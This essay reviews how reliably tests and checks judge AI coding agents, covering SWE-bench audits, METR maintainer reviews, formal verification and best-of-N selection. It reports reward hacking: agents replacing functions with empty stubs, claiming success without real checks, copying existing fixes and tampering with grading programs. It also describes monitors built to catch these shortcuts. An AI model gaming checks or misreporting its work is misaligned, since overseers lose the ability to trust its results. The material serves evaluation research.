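The pass rate does not cover speed or readability. The broken features are a different kind of shortcoming, because tests could detect them but the agents could not reliably avoid them. The same is true of one component needed to start Linux on some processors. The agents' version was over 60 kilobytes, above the limit of 32, so the finished compiler calls GCC for that step instead. Better checks alone would not have fixed these failures, because Carlini knew about them and tried hard to get the agents to fix several of the limitations.

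*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review of the code by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed. He thought that translating and rewriting existing software was becoming a task for AI, and that design and stewardship would matter more as a result.

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun was a project of this sort. Sumner created Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). He estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

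Bun's tests made this possible. They contain a million assertions and are written in TypeScript, so they work whichever language Bun itself is written in. Sumner also wanted the new version to behave like the old one, with as few changes as possible, so tests of the old behaviour covered much more of what he wanted than tests usually do. In the first full run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and within a week every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

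Besides using the tests, Sumner had at least two other agents review the changes made by each agent that wrote code. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They found bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible, including some that would have made the program use memory after releasing it. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output. At one stage, he asked them to get every part of the program to compile, and they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the agents stopped producing them within a few hours.

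Sumner wanted to move Bun to Rust because the tests missed some crashes and memory leaks, which reached users in earlier versions even though the team ran the tests on every change. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems, so the move added a second automatic check where the tests were weak. The protection is incomplete because the translated code still contains sections that switch off some of Rust's safety rules. After merging the new version, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and dealt with the findings.

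Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June 2026 and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) examined the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found evidence that it contained the Rust version. No test suite can replace a month of everyday use by many people, though such use is better at revealing crashes than rare faults or security holes.

### A good reference does not guarantee success

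Both projects were successes that the people behind them chose to report, so a benchmark gives a better idea of how often agents manage work of this kind. *Multi-Step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents 69 large tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests in which the agent has to keep extending its own code. One task, for example, is to write an interpreter for the language Lua and then update it for successive versions of the language. For every request, the instructions and the hidden tests are both based on an existing source of truth, such as a published standard or the recorded behaviour of the original program. This reduces the risk that the tests depend on things the agent could not know.

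The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks were never completed by any model. An attempt counts only if every request in the chain gets full credit, and the chains have about eight requests on average. An agent that passed each request 81% of the time, independently, would complete 18.5% of eight-request chains, so the figure is compatible with agents doing most individual steps well. But Zeng and colleagues also found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. An excellent hidden check will detect these failures, but it doesn't help the agent during the work unless the agent can run something like it, as Carlini's and Sumner's agents could.

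### What happens when a model trains on a weaker check

Most repositories have far fewer tests than Bun, and their tests cover a single change. The Qwen Team studied reinforcement learning that uses such tests as the reward. The tests check only the final code, so an agent that copies an existing fix also passes.

*The Verification Horizon* reports an automated review of how agents behaved after the team had blocked the obvious shortcuts. The team had removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. Agents still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. They tampered with the grading program in 8.3% of attempts, and only 41% of those passed. Agents may tamper mostly on tasks they would have failed anyway, so these figures don't prove that tampering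 lowers the score. They do suggest that the precautions had stopped tampering from helping agents pass, while retrieving solutions still helped.

To counter cheating, the team added a monitor that examines the whole record of an attempt, including the commands, the files opened and any network access. When the record matches a known pattern of cheating, the training procedure reduces the reward. At regular intervals, an AI reviewer reads a sample of new attempts, and the team adds any recurring new shortcut to the list of known patterns. The table compares a model trained with the monitor to one trained without it, on three versions of SWE-bench. A resolution that passes the tests counts as "hacked" if it triggers the monitor and "clean" if it doesn't.

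| Benchmark | Hacked, no monitor | Hacked, with monitor | Clean, no monitor | Clean, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% | 0.70% | 36.49% | 64.98% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% | 0.84% | 50.73% | 66.33% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61% | 0.13% | 33.43% | 50.27% |
| Average | 28.57% | 0.56% | 40.22% | 60.53% |

Since every passing attempt is either hacked or clean, the hacked and clean rates add up to the ordinary pass rate. That pass rate averaged 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. Anyone who looked only at the tests would have picked the wrong model on all three benchmarks. The training curves show that, without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while the share of clean solutions fell sharply.

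The main weakness of this experiment is that the team trained one model to avoid triggering a monitor, then used the same monitor to judge which solutions were "clean". A shortcut that the monitor doesn't recognise counts as clean, and training gave that model more incentive to use one. If the other model had no undetected hacks, about a third of the trained model's clean solutions would have to be undetected hacks to explain the whole 20.3-point improvement. That would be a lot to miss, but a smaller number could still exaggerate the gain. Having people grade a sample of solutions without knowing which model wrote them would resolve much of this doubt. A clean solution can also simply be wrong, because "clean" means only that it passed the tests without a known shortcut.

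The team also used the AI judge described earlier to remove tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that didn't match the instructions. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on the Multilingual and Pro benchmarks and similar results on Verified. Filtering removes tasks whose tests reward the wrong solution, whereas monitoring catches agents that use improper methods to reach a correct one.

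Zeng and colleagues took a third approach and attacked their own tests before releasing them. In one speed task, an early version of the check recorded a false 194-fold speedup for an attack, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. The check now changes the inputs every time it measures. More generally, their grading programs rebuild the agent's software from its source code and run it without permission to read the expected answers or write the score. These measures work against any agent that tries the same shortcut, whereas a monitor has to recognise the attempt. But they protect only against attacks that somebody has thought of, so it makes sense to use a monitor as well.

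### How much a weak check costs

The simplest way to optimise against a check is to have an agent make N attempts and keep the one with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar prove how much this gains in an idealised case. Let G be the true quality of an attempt and P the score it gets from the check. Both are measured in standard deviations from their average, both follow the normal bell-shaped distribution jointly, and the correlation between them is r. Then

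G = rP + √(1 − r²) Z,

where Z is the part of the quality that the check doesn't see. Z has an average of zero and is independent of P, so choosing an attempt for its high score leaves the average of Z at zero. The expected quality of the chosen attempt is therefore

E[G] = r × E[highest of N scores].

With 16 attempts, the highest score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the highest-scoring attempt therefore gains 1.77 standard deviations with a perfect check (r = 1) and half that, 0.88, with a check that has r = 0.5.

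| Attempts | Gain, r = 1 | Gain, r = 0.8 | Gain, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.87 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 |

Each additional attempt adds less to the gain, so making up for a weak check takes many more attempts. With r = 0.5, an agent needs about 32 attempts to match the gain from 4 attempts with a perfect check, and roughly 2,800 to match the gain from 16. If attempts are cheap and the agent makes only a few dozen, improving the check will often be worth more than adding attempts.

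Real scores don't follow the formula closely. Reddy M and Karmakar tested a check with a correlation of about 0.50 on small generated programs, and with 4,096 attempts it achieved 0.32 of the perfect check's gain. They also tested AI judges whose correlation with the truth was about 0.12, and with 32 attempts these achieved 0.74 of the perfect check's gain. Correlation measures how well a check does across all attempts, but selection depends on whether it scores the best ones highest. A check can be poor at comparing mediocre attempts and still be good at selecting the best one, or the reverse.

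### Why quality can fall

In this model, every extra attempt raises the expected quality, if only a little, as long as r is above zero. But true quality can fall under heavy optimisation. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, a learned check chose small programs by their surface features. The programs' true score, the fraction of test cases they got right, rose until about 512 attempts and then dropped to 0.10 at 2,048. When the researchers chose programs by running them, the true score climbed to 0.83.

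The model can't produce such a fall because it assumes that Z is independent of the score. Under that assumption, an attempt with an extremely high score is no more likely than any other to have a hidden fault. Reward hacking breaks the assumption because attempts that take shortcuts get high scores despite their low quality.

Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 is a worthless shortcut to which the check gives its highest score. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one is a shortcut is 1.6%. With 1,000 attempts it is 63%, and with 4,096 it is 98%, so the search nearly always ends with worthless work. An evaluator who first tried the check on 300 attempts would have a 74% chance of seeing no shortcuts. The same check can therefore look reliable in a trial and fail in a long search.

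Reinforcement learning can make shortcuts more common with each round, whereas choosing among attempts doesn't change the agent, so shortcuts stay at one in 1,000. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed learned check, the score from the check kept rising while the true score fell by 90%. In another run, they kept updating the check with true results for 10% of the work, and the final true score was six times as high. These were small experiments meant to demonstrate a mechanism. In a larger set of programs, quality under repeated selection levelled off but did not fall, so a decline is possible but not inevitable. The benefit of updating the check fits the Qwen Team's experience with a monitor that it revised throughout training.

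### Proof against a specification

Formal verification eliminates one kind of false pass, in which code uses a shortcut that works on the tested inputs but fails on others. A programmer writes the specification in a mathematical language, and a program called a verifier checks a proof that the code meets it for every possible input.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. One problem was that a verifier only accepts or rejects, so a model whose attempts all fail gets no guidance. They therefore gave partial credit based on the share of required steps that the verifier could prove. On DafnyBench, a benchmark of verified programs, the model trained this way succeeded on 93.5% of unseen tasks, compared with 71.0% for a model trained on acceptance or rejection alone.

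A model can also make the proof easy by changing the specification or by assuming what it should prove. Ma and colleagues compare the submitted specification with the original and check for such assumptions. Any submission that fails either check scores lower than an honest but incomplete proof.

One of their examples shows how much still depends on the specification. A function searches a list for a value and returns the position i of its first occurrence, or the length of the list if the value isn't there. The specification has three conditions:

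- i lies between zero and the length of the list.
- If i is less than the length, the value at position i is the one the user is looking for.
- No earlier position contains that value.

If the programmer forgets the last condition, a function that always returns the length of the list satisfies the specification. The verifier will correctly certify it, even though the function never finds anything.

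This is a minor problem for mathematics, because the statement to prove is usually what the mathematician wants to know. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a general construction for one problem, another AI system to prove that it worked, and a third to write the proof in a form the proof assistant Lean could check. For software, writing the specification is a large part of the work. Ma and colleagues also used SWE-Proof, a benchmark that pairs issues from SWE-bench Verified with formal specifications of the behaviour each fix requires. The median specification has 117 lines, whereas the average reference patch in the original SWE-bench changes about 33.

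After training, the model proved its code correct on all the unseen SWE-Proof tasks. The proofs concern a separate Python program that models the required behaviour, so they don't cover the repository itself. In another setting, the model also had to supply a patch for the repository, and its patches passed the project's hidden tests for 72.5% of issues, up from 59.6% before training. This rise suggests that learning to write proofs helped the model with ordinary repairs. The gap between 100% and 72.5% doesn't measure how often proved code is wrong, because the settings differ.

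A proof could guarantee that the clinic's booking system never gives two patients the same slot, whatever order the requests arrive in. But if the doctors deliberately double-book short appointments and nobody told the person who wrote the specification, the system will reject those bookings every time.

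## How often do hidden tests misjudge a fix?

The developers who wrote the tests used in SWE-bench wanted to confirm that their own fixes worked. They had no reason to make the tests accept every other good fix or reject every bad one. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often these tests reject good fixes and accept bad ones.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. These were the tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults:

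- In 35.5%, the tests were too strict. They required a particular way of writing the fix and so rejected many fixes that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the task description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI's example of a strict test comes from pylint, a collection of tools for examining Python code. One tool draws diagrams of a program's structure, and a user opened an issue asking for it to show the type of each variable where the programmer had declared one. The developers who fixed this wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and their tests import it by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. An agent's fix can draw the diagrams correctly and still fail, because the test file stops with an error when it can't find get_annotation.

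The example of unstated functionality comes from SymPy. Its function nthroot_mod finds the values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers fixed this and two other reported problems in a single pull request, and their tests cover all three. The benchmark's description contains only the report about x = 0. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

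### How many of the 500 tasks are flawed?

The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks it covered (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% figure is much higher because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a model can fail repeatedly because the tests reject correct fixes. Some of the 362 unaudited tasks may also be flawed, so 16% is a minimum if OpenAI's judgments are right.

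Brand and Denain had put the figure at 5–10% in June 2025. They also started with hard tasks, the 85 that none of the five leading submissions had solved. They examined 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the submissions solved, the share rises to 10%.

The choice of tasks explains the gap between 59.4% and 16%, but only part of the gap between 16% and Brand and Denain's estimate. At their rate of 35%, OpenAI's 138 tasks would include 48 flawed ones (just under 10% of the benchmark) instead of 82. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rest, since their 14 flawed tasks out of 40 are consistent with a true rate of roughly 22% to 50%, so the reviewers must have judged differently. Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict, to get an upper bound, but OpenAI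 had at least six people look at each task, and any fault that one of them noticed was rechecked.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) avoided the sampling problem by checking all 500 tasks. They asked two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether every correct fix a competent developer might write from the description would pass the fail-to-pass tests. The judges read the description and the tests, but not the reference patch, and answered on a scale from 1 to 4. A task counted as "overspecified" only if both judges gave it a 3 or a 4.

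By this standard, 117 tasks (23%) are overspecified. One task is to stop a date field in Django, a framework for building websites, from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test passes only if the field returns exactly the text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. Of the 117 tasks, 78 scored 3, meaning that their tests allow only one of several acceptable behaviours. The other 39 scored 4, meaning that their tests depend on how the developers wrote the fix. Those 39 make up 8% of the benchmark, which is within Brand and Denain's range. Much of the disagreement between the published figures may therefore be about how serious a fault has to be before it counts.

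The judges mostly flagged tasks that agents fail. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved. This fits OpenAI's finding that faults are common among hard tasks, and it suggests that they are relatively rare among easy ones.

Aggarwal and Hu also checked whether the tests in the flagged tasks had rejected correct patches. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the originals, and 61% passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because looser tests can also let bad fixes through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, a much lower rate. Accepting the new grades for the flagged tasks would add 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points, to the score of each top-30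 submission.

### Models that have already seen the answers

An agent can pass a test that depends on an unstated detail if it already knows the detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the task description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning includes a note that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1, which the model could only have learned in training.

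OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test how much of the benchmark three models had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one reference patch exactly from a short piece of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and its fix from the task ID alone.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how often models had already seen the tasks used to test them. Human experts described each issue to a model piece by piece, without showing it the code, and checked its answers for details it had not been told. Each model showed clear evidence of having seen more than 65% of the tasks, and for more than 18% it could recall parts of the patch or the tests. The researchers then disguised the repositories by renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.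 The same changes did not lower scores on tasks created after the models' release, so the disguise itself does not seem to make the tasks harder.

### The replacement has the same faults

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks require larger changes and come with written requirements. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By July, OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrawn its recommendation.

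According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents explored each repository, ran its tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Of the 286 tasks, 200 were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers looked at each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the automatic analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. This is a share of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for Verified, but it leaves out any faults the filter missed in the other 445 tasks.

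OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** insist on details of the code that the instructions leave open.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.

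Low-coverage tests cause false passes, and the other three mainly cause false fails. The two reviews overlapped on the kind of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most on low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents for only 4.1% (about 30). OpenAI notes that the engineers more often gave a task several labels, while the agents tended to miss additional problems. Low coverage is probably also harder to spot, because it produces passes, which a reviewer has little reason to investigate without first asking what the test leaves out. An overly strict test produces a series of failed attempts that an agent can investigate.

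A model can pass a broken task because the tests are weak, because it guesses the missing detail, or because it has memorized the answer. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3% of all tasks, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired the benchmark, which several of them had helped to build or maintain at Scale AI. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. This doesn't mean that two-thirds of the tests were wrong, because about half of the 480 had faults in the grading setup, such as a script that ran every test in a repository when only a few were relevant. The faults that bear on the tests themselves were less common:

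| Main fault | Repaired | Removed | Share of 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | 19% |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | 2% |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | 5% |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | 3% |

One repaired task asks for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test accepts only the name of its folder without the ending, "Sample". Two agent setups followed the instructions, reported "Sample.app" and failed. No system had solved this task before, but all five systems that the researchers tried solved it after the instructions were changed to require removing the ending. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any earlier setup, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of them, so the earlier failures on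 those tasks were little evidence of the agents' ability.

To check that a repair was sufficient, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a fix from the new instructions, and that fix had to pass the hidden tests. With the repairs in place and internet access blocked, the best system solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. But apart from one added check, the engineers did not write new tests for the tasks they kept, so the 99.4% may still include incorrect fixes.

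### Wrong fixes that pass

Finding false passes requires either better tests or a careful comparison with the reference patch. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench, then looked for patches that had passed the original tests but behaved differently from the reference patch on the new ones. Two of the researchers reviewed each difference by hand. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests, where 92 of the 584 passing patches were wrong.

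In one such task, a function in the plotting library seaborn has to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test covers only points missing both their x and y values. An agent's patch passed, although it stops with an error when only one is missing. Yu and Zhu's group also found faults in the program that reads the test results, which in some cases read a comment as the name of a test. Together, incomplete tests and these faults had let 345 wrong patches count as correct across Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark.

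Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran all of the projects' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the reference patch, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't always a mistake, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and found 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that these had raised the agents' scores by just over 6 percentage points.

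*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher estimate. GPT-5 first wrote tests for lines of code that the original tests never reached. It then wrote subtly faulty versions of each fix, kept the ones that passed, and wrote more tests to catch them. The 30 leading submissions had 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%. The top submission's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place. Scores dropped by a similar amount on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, so a benchmark that is harder for agents doesn't necessarily have better tests.

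The additional tests from *UTBoost* reject only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, so the result depends heavily on how thorough the new tests are. The increase from 11% to 20% therefore does not show that agents had become more careless.

How often hidden tests misjudge a fix also depends on how fair the tests are. *SWE-ABS* inspected its new tests and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests required details of the reference patch. It corrected these tests before reporting results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is a count of tasks, so it doesn't show what share of correct patches the tests rejected. *SWE-ABS* also classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand, and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

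An example from Yu, Cao and colleagues shows how hard it can be to say whether a patch is wrong. An issue asks Django's developers to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new method works only if the password is text, so the reference patch converts it to text. Twenty-five patches didn't, and they fail if someone has stored the password as a number. The researchers count these patches as wrong. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and OpenAI's reviewers might have said that a test for them checks unstated functionality. An experienced Django developer may think the conversion too obvious to mention, but the developer who merged the original pull request had not tested for it.

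Maintainers also look for more than correct behaviour, and METR (2026) found that they would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests in its study.

### How the two kinds of error combine

False fails lower a score and false passes raise it, so a benchmark can have many of both and still report a plausible average. Aggarwal and Hu's regrading and the *SWE-ABS* results both concern the top 30 submissions to Verified, and putting them together gives a rough idea of the size of each error. The patches in *SWE-ABS* amount to an average score of 74%. Out of every 100 attempts by these submissions:

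| | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fix is right | 59 | 7–12 |
| Fix is wrong | 15 | 14–20 |

On these figures, between 66 and 71 of the 100 fixes are right, so the average score is only 3 to 8 points too high. But the tests misjudge more than a fifth of the attempts. In the earlier formula, the false-fail rate is 10–17% and the false-pass rate is 42–50%. The score is therefore good enough to show roughly how capable these agents are, but the tests are less reliable for deciding whether to accept a particular patch.

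The estimate is rough because the two studies may not have used exactly the same 30 submissions, and both relied on tests that a language model had written or changed. The table overstates false fails if the loosened tests accept some bad fixes, and overstates false passes if the strengthened tests reject some good ones. The errors also don't affect every submission equally, as the change at the top of the ranking shows.

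### Finding broken tasks automatically

People have put a lot of work into checking and repairing these benchmarks. To create Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, for a total of 5,097 reviews. The February 2026 audit added at least 828 reviews, and the July audit added another 1,430. To repair SWE-bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task.

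The first round of reviews was meant to remove unfair tests, but it missed the roughly 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI found later. A reviewer reading a test has to imagine other ways of fixing the bug to notice that the test would reject them. Dan and colleagues found that capable agents can supply those alternative fixes. Comparing the instructions with the tests had missed 39 of their 200 suspicious tasks, which they found only by examining failed attempts.

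Language models can do much of the reading at far lower cost. Aggarwal and Hu tested their two judges on 206 tasks that earlier human reviews or agents' results had suggested were either overspecified or sound. The judges flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. Many of the 206 tasks were clear cases on which three human reviewers had agreed. The two judges agreed with each other noticeably less often across all of Verified than on these tasks, so they probably make more mistakes on borderline cases.

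The Qwen Team's judge, described earlier, was less reliable at judging whether tests matched their instructions. *The Verification Horizon* also reports that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be low quality than tasks it usually solved. When a model keeps failing a task, developers therefore have reason to check the task for flaws before concluding that it is hard.

A judge's opinion is also hard to check. Aggarwal and Hu cite results from Task Verification Bench, a benchmark of such tools, showing that counting every flag on a broken task as a success can overstate a tool's detection rate by up to 54 percentage points. Several newer methods therefore produce evidence that someone can verify.

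One way to find tests that misjudge fixes is to write a fix that meets the task description and show that the tests reject it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes such an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used for training. Two AI systems rated every check in the fail-to-pass tests, then ran the tests on alternative fixes. They found tests that reject correct work in 1,091 tasks, or 48%. Both systems confirmed 963 of these, and they disagreed about the other 128. The systems still have to judge whether each alternative fix is correct, but a developer can check that judgment by reading and running the fix.

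Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SPECGUARD*, look for tasks in which no program could satisfy both the description and the tests. One AI agent turns the description into a formal specification for the proof assistant Lean without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests. If the two conflict, Lean can prove it. The researchers tried this on SWE-bench tasks whose tests they had deliberately changed to contradict the description:

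| Verdict, using GPT-5.6 Sol | SPECGUARD | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| "No conflict" on a contradictory task | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| "Conflict" on an unchanged task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SPECGUARD missed fewer conflicts than the judge partly because it could return no verdict, which it did on 34.9% of the contradictory tasks, while the judge always gave one. It proved a conflict in 51.1% of them. The proofs are about the translations, so they are reliable only when the translations are faithful, and a manual check found that 52 of 60 were. SPECGUARD identified nine of 22 conflicts that had arisen naturally in recent projects. It can't help with the pylint task, because a fix can satisfy both the description and the tests if the agent happens to choose the right name.

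Unclear descriptions also cause problems for tools that look for false passes. *TestJack* generates tests that the reference solution passes and agents' solutions fail. *TestJack* (2026) reports that in 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, the description omits a requirement that most otherwise successful models skip. For those tasks, we can't tell from a failed test whether the agent made a mistake or the description was incomplete.

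Repairing a task is harder than finding the fault. In the SWE-Gym audit, a repair usually added the missing requirement to the description and left the tests unchanged. A repair counted as successful only if two models agreed that the new text didn't give away the solution and the task then passed a full repeat of the audit. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 succeeded.

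## Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

Even perfect tests would cover only part of what a maintainer considers before merging a pull request. The maintainer also reads the code, looks for tests and documentation, and considers whether colleagues could work with it later. METR has measured how often code that passes the tests fails this kind of review, first with its own staff as reviewers and then with maintainers.

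### Eighteen tasks from two large projects

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) evaluated an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two open-source repositories. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. As in SWE-bench, the agent passed if its code passed hidden tests from the human pull request.

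The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed one randomly chosen attempt for each of 15 tasks, leaving out attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but the reviewers judged that none of the 15 could be merged as submitted. The four that passed needed only about 26 minutes of repair each.

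| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts without adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Problems outside the core function were about as common in passing attempts as in failing ones. A pass was therefore good evidence that the code worked, but weak evidence about the rest. The sample is tiny, though. Even if half of all passing pull requests were mergeable, there would be a 6% chance that none in a sample of four was.

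### A correct function with four other problems

One of the stdlib-js tasks was to write sliceGraphemeClusters, a function that returns part of a text without splitting any character. A grapheme cluster, which a reader sees as one character, may be several units to a computer. The family emoji, for instance, consists of four people joined by invisible characters, and JavaScript's built-in slice function can cut it in the middle. The new function had to count whole clusters instead. Given a tulip, a family and a pointing hand, and asked for the piece from position 1 up to but not including position 2, it should return the family, because positions start at zero.

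The human developers had written 26 tests for ten kinds of input, including empty texts, negative positions (which count from the end) and positions beyond the end. The agent's function passed them all but works differently from the human version. The human version calls an existing function to count the clusters, then steps through the text and copies the ones it needs. The agent's version lists every boundary between clusters, derives the count from that list and cuts the text at the right two boundaries.

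METR considered the two versions functionally identical, but marked the agent's pull request down in all four of the other categories. The agent had written its own code for counting clusters when the library already had a function for it, and had added input checks that the reviewers thought redundant. The pull request also had formatting errors and inadequate tests and documentation. These faults would take someone about 15 minutes to fix.

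Better instructions might have prevented some of these problems. The agent's prompt did not ask for documentation, and METR used a basic harness. But the prompt did ask the agent to run any formatting checks the project had, and three of the four passing attempts still had formatting or typing errors. The two projects are also unusually demanding. Each has hundreds of contributors and needs strict rules to stay manageable, whereas a small project might have accepted the function as it was.

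### Four maintainers review 296 patches

For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 of the human-written reference patches. Judging by the sample sizes for each model, 265 of the model-written patches had passed the tests. Human fixes for these tasks averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the first study.

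Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the repositories. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. This matters because reviewers may hold AI-written code to a different standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which developers rated how willing they were to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing when an AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing.

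The blinding was imperfect, since maintainers could have recognised a fix from their own project or guessed from a patch's style that a model had written it. They also saw the same issue several times, with patches from different models, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

One objection is that the maintainers could not run their usual tests and formatting checks, which did not work on such old versions of the code, and had to rely on METR's assurance that the patches had passed. This could have made them more cautious, or caused them to miss faults that the tools would have flagged. They reviewed the human patches under the same conditions, so comparing the agents' patches with those removes at least part of the effect. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which was a considerable concession to the agents, since all four passing pull requests in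 the first study had inadequate tests.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged every one of them years before. They usually thought the rejected ones were close: on average, they rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable. So a rejection can reflect one maintainer's taste on one day, and counting every rejection as the agent's failure would be unfair. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

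adjusted acceptance rate = share of attempts accepted / 0.68.

A model that gets 34% of its attempts accepted has an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

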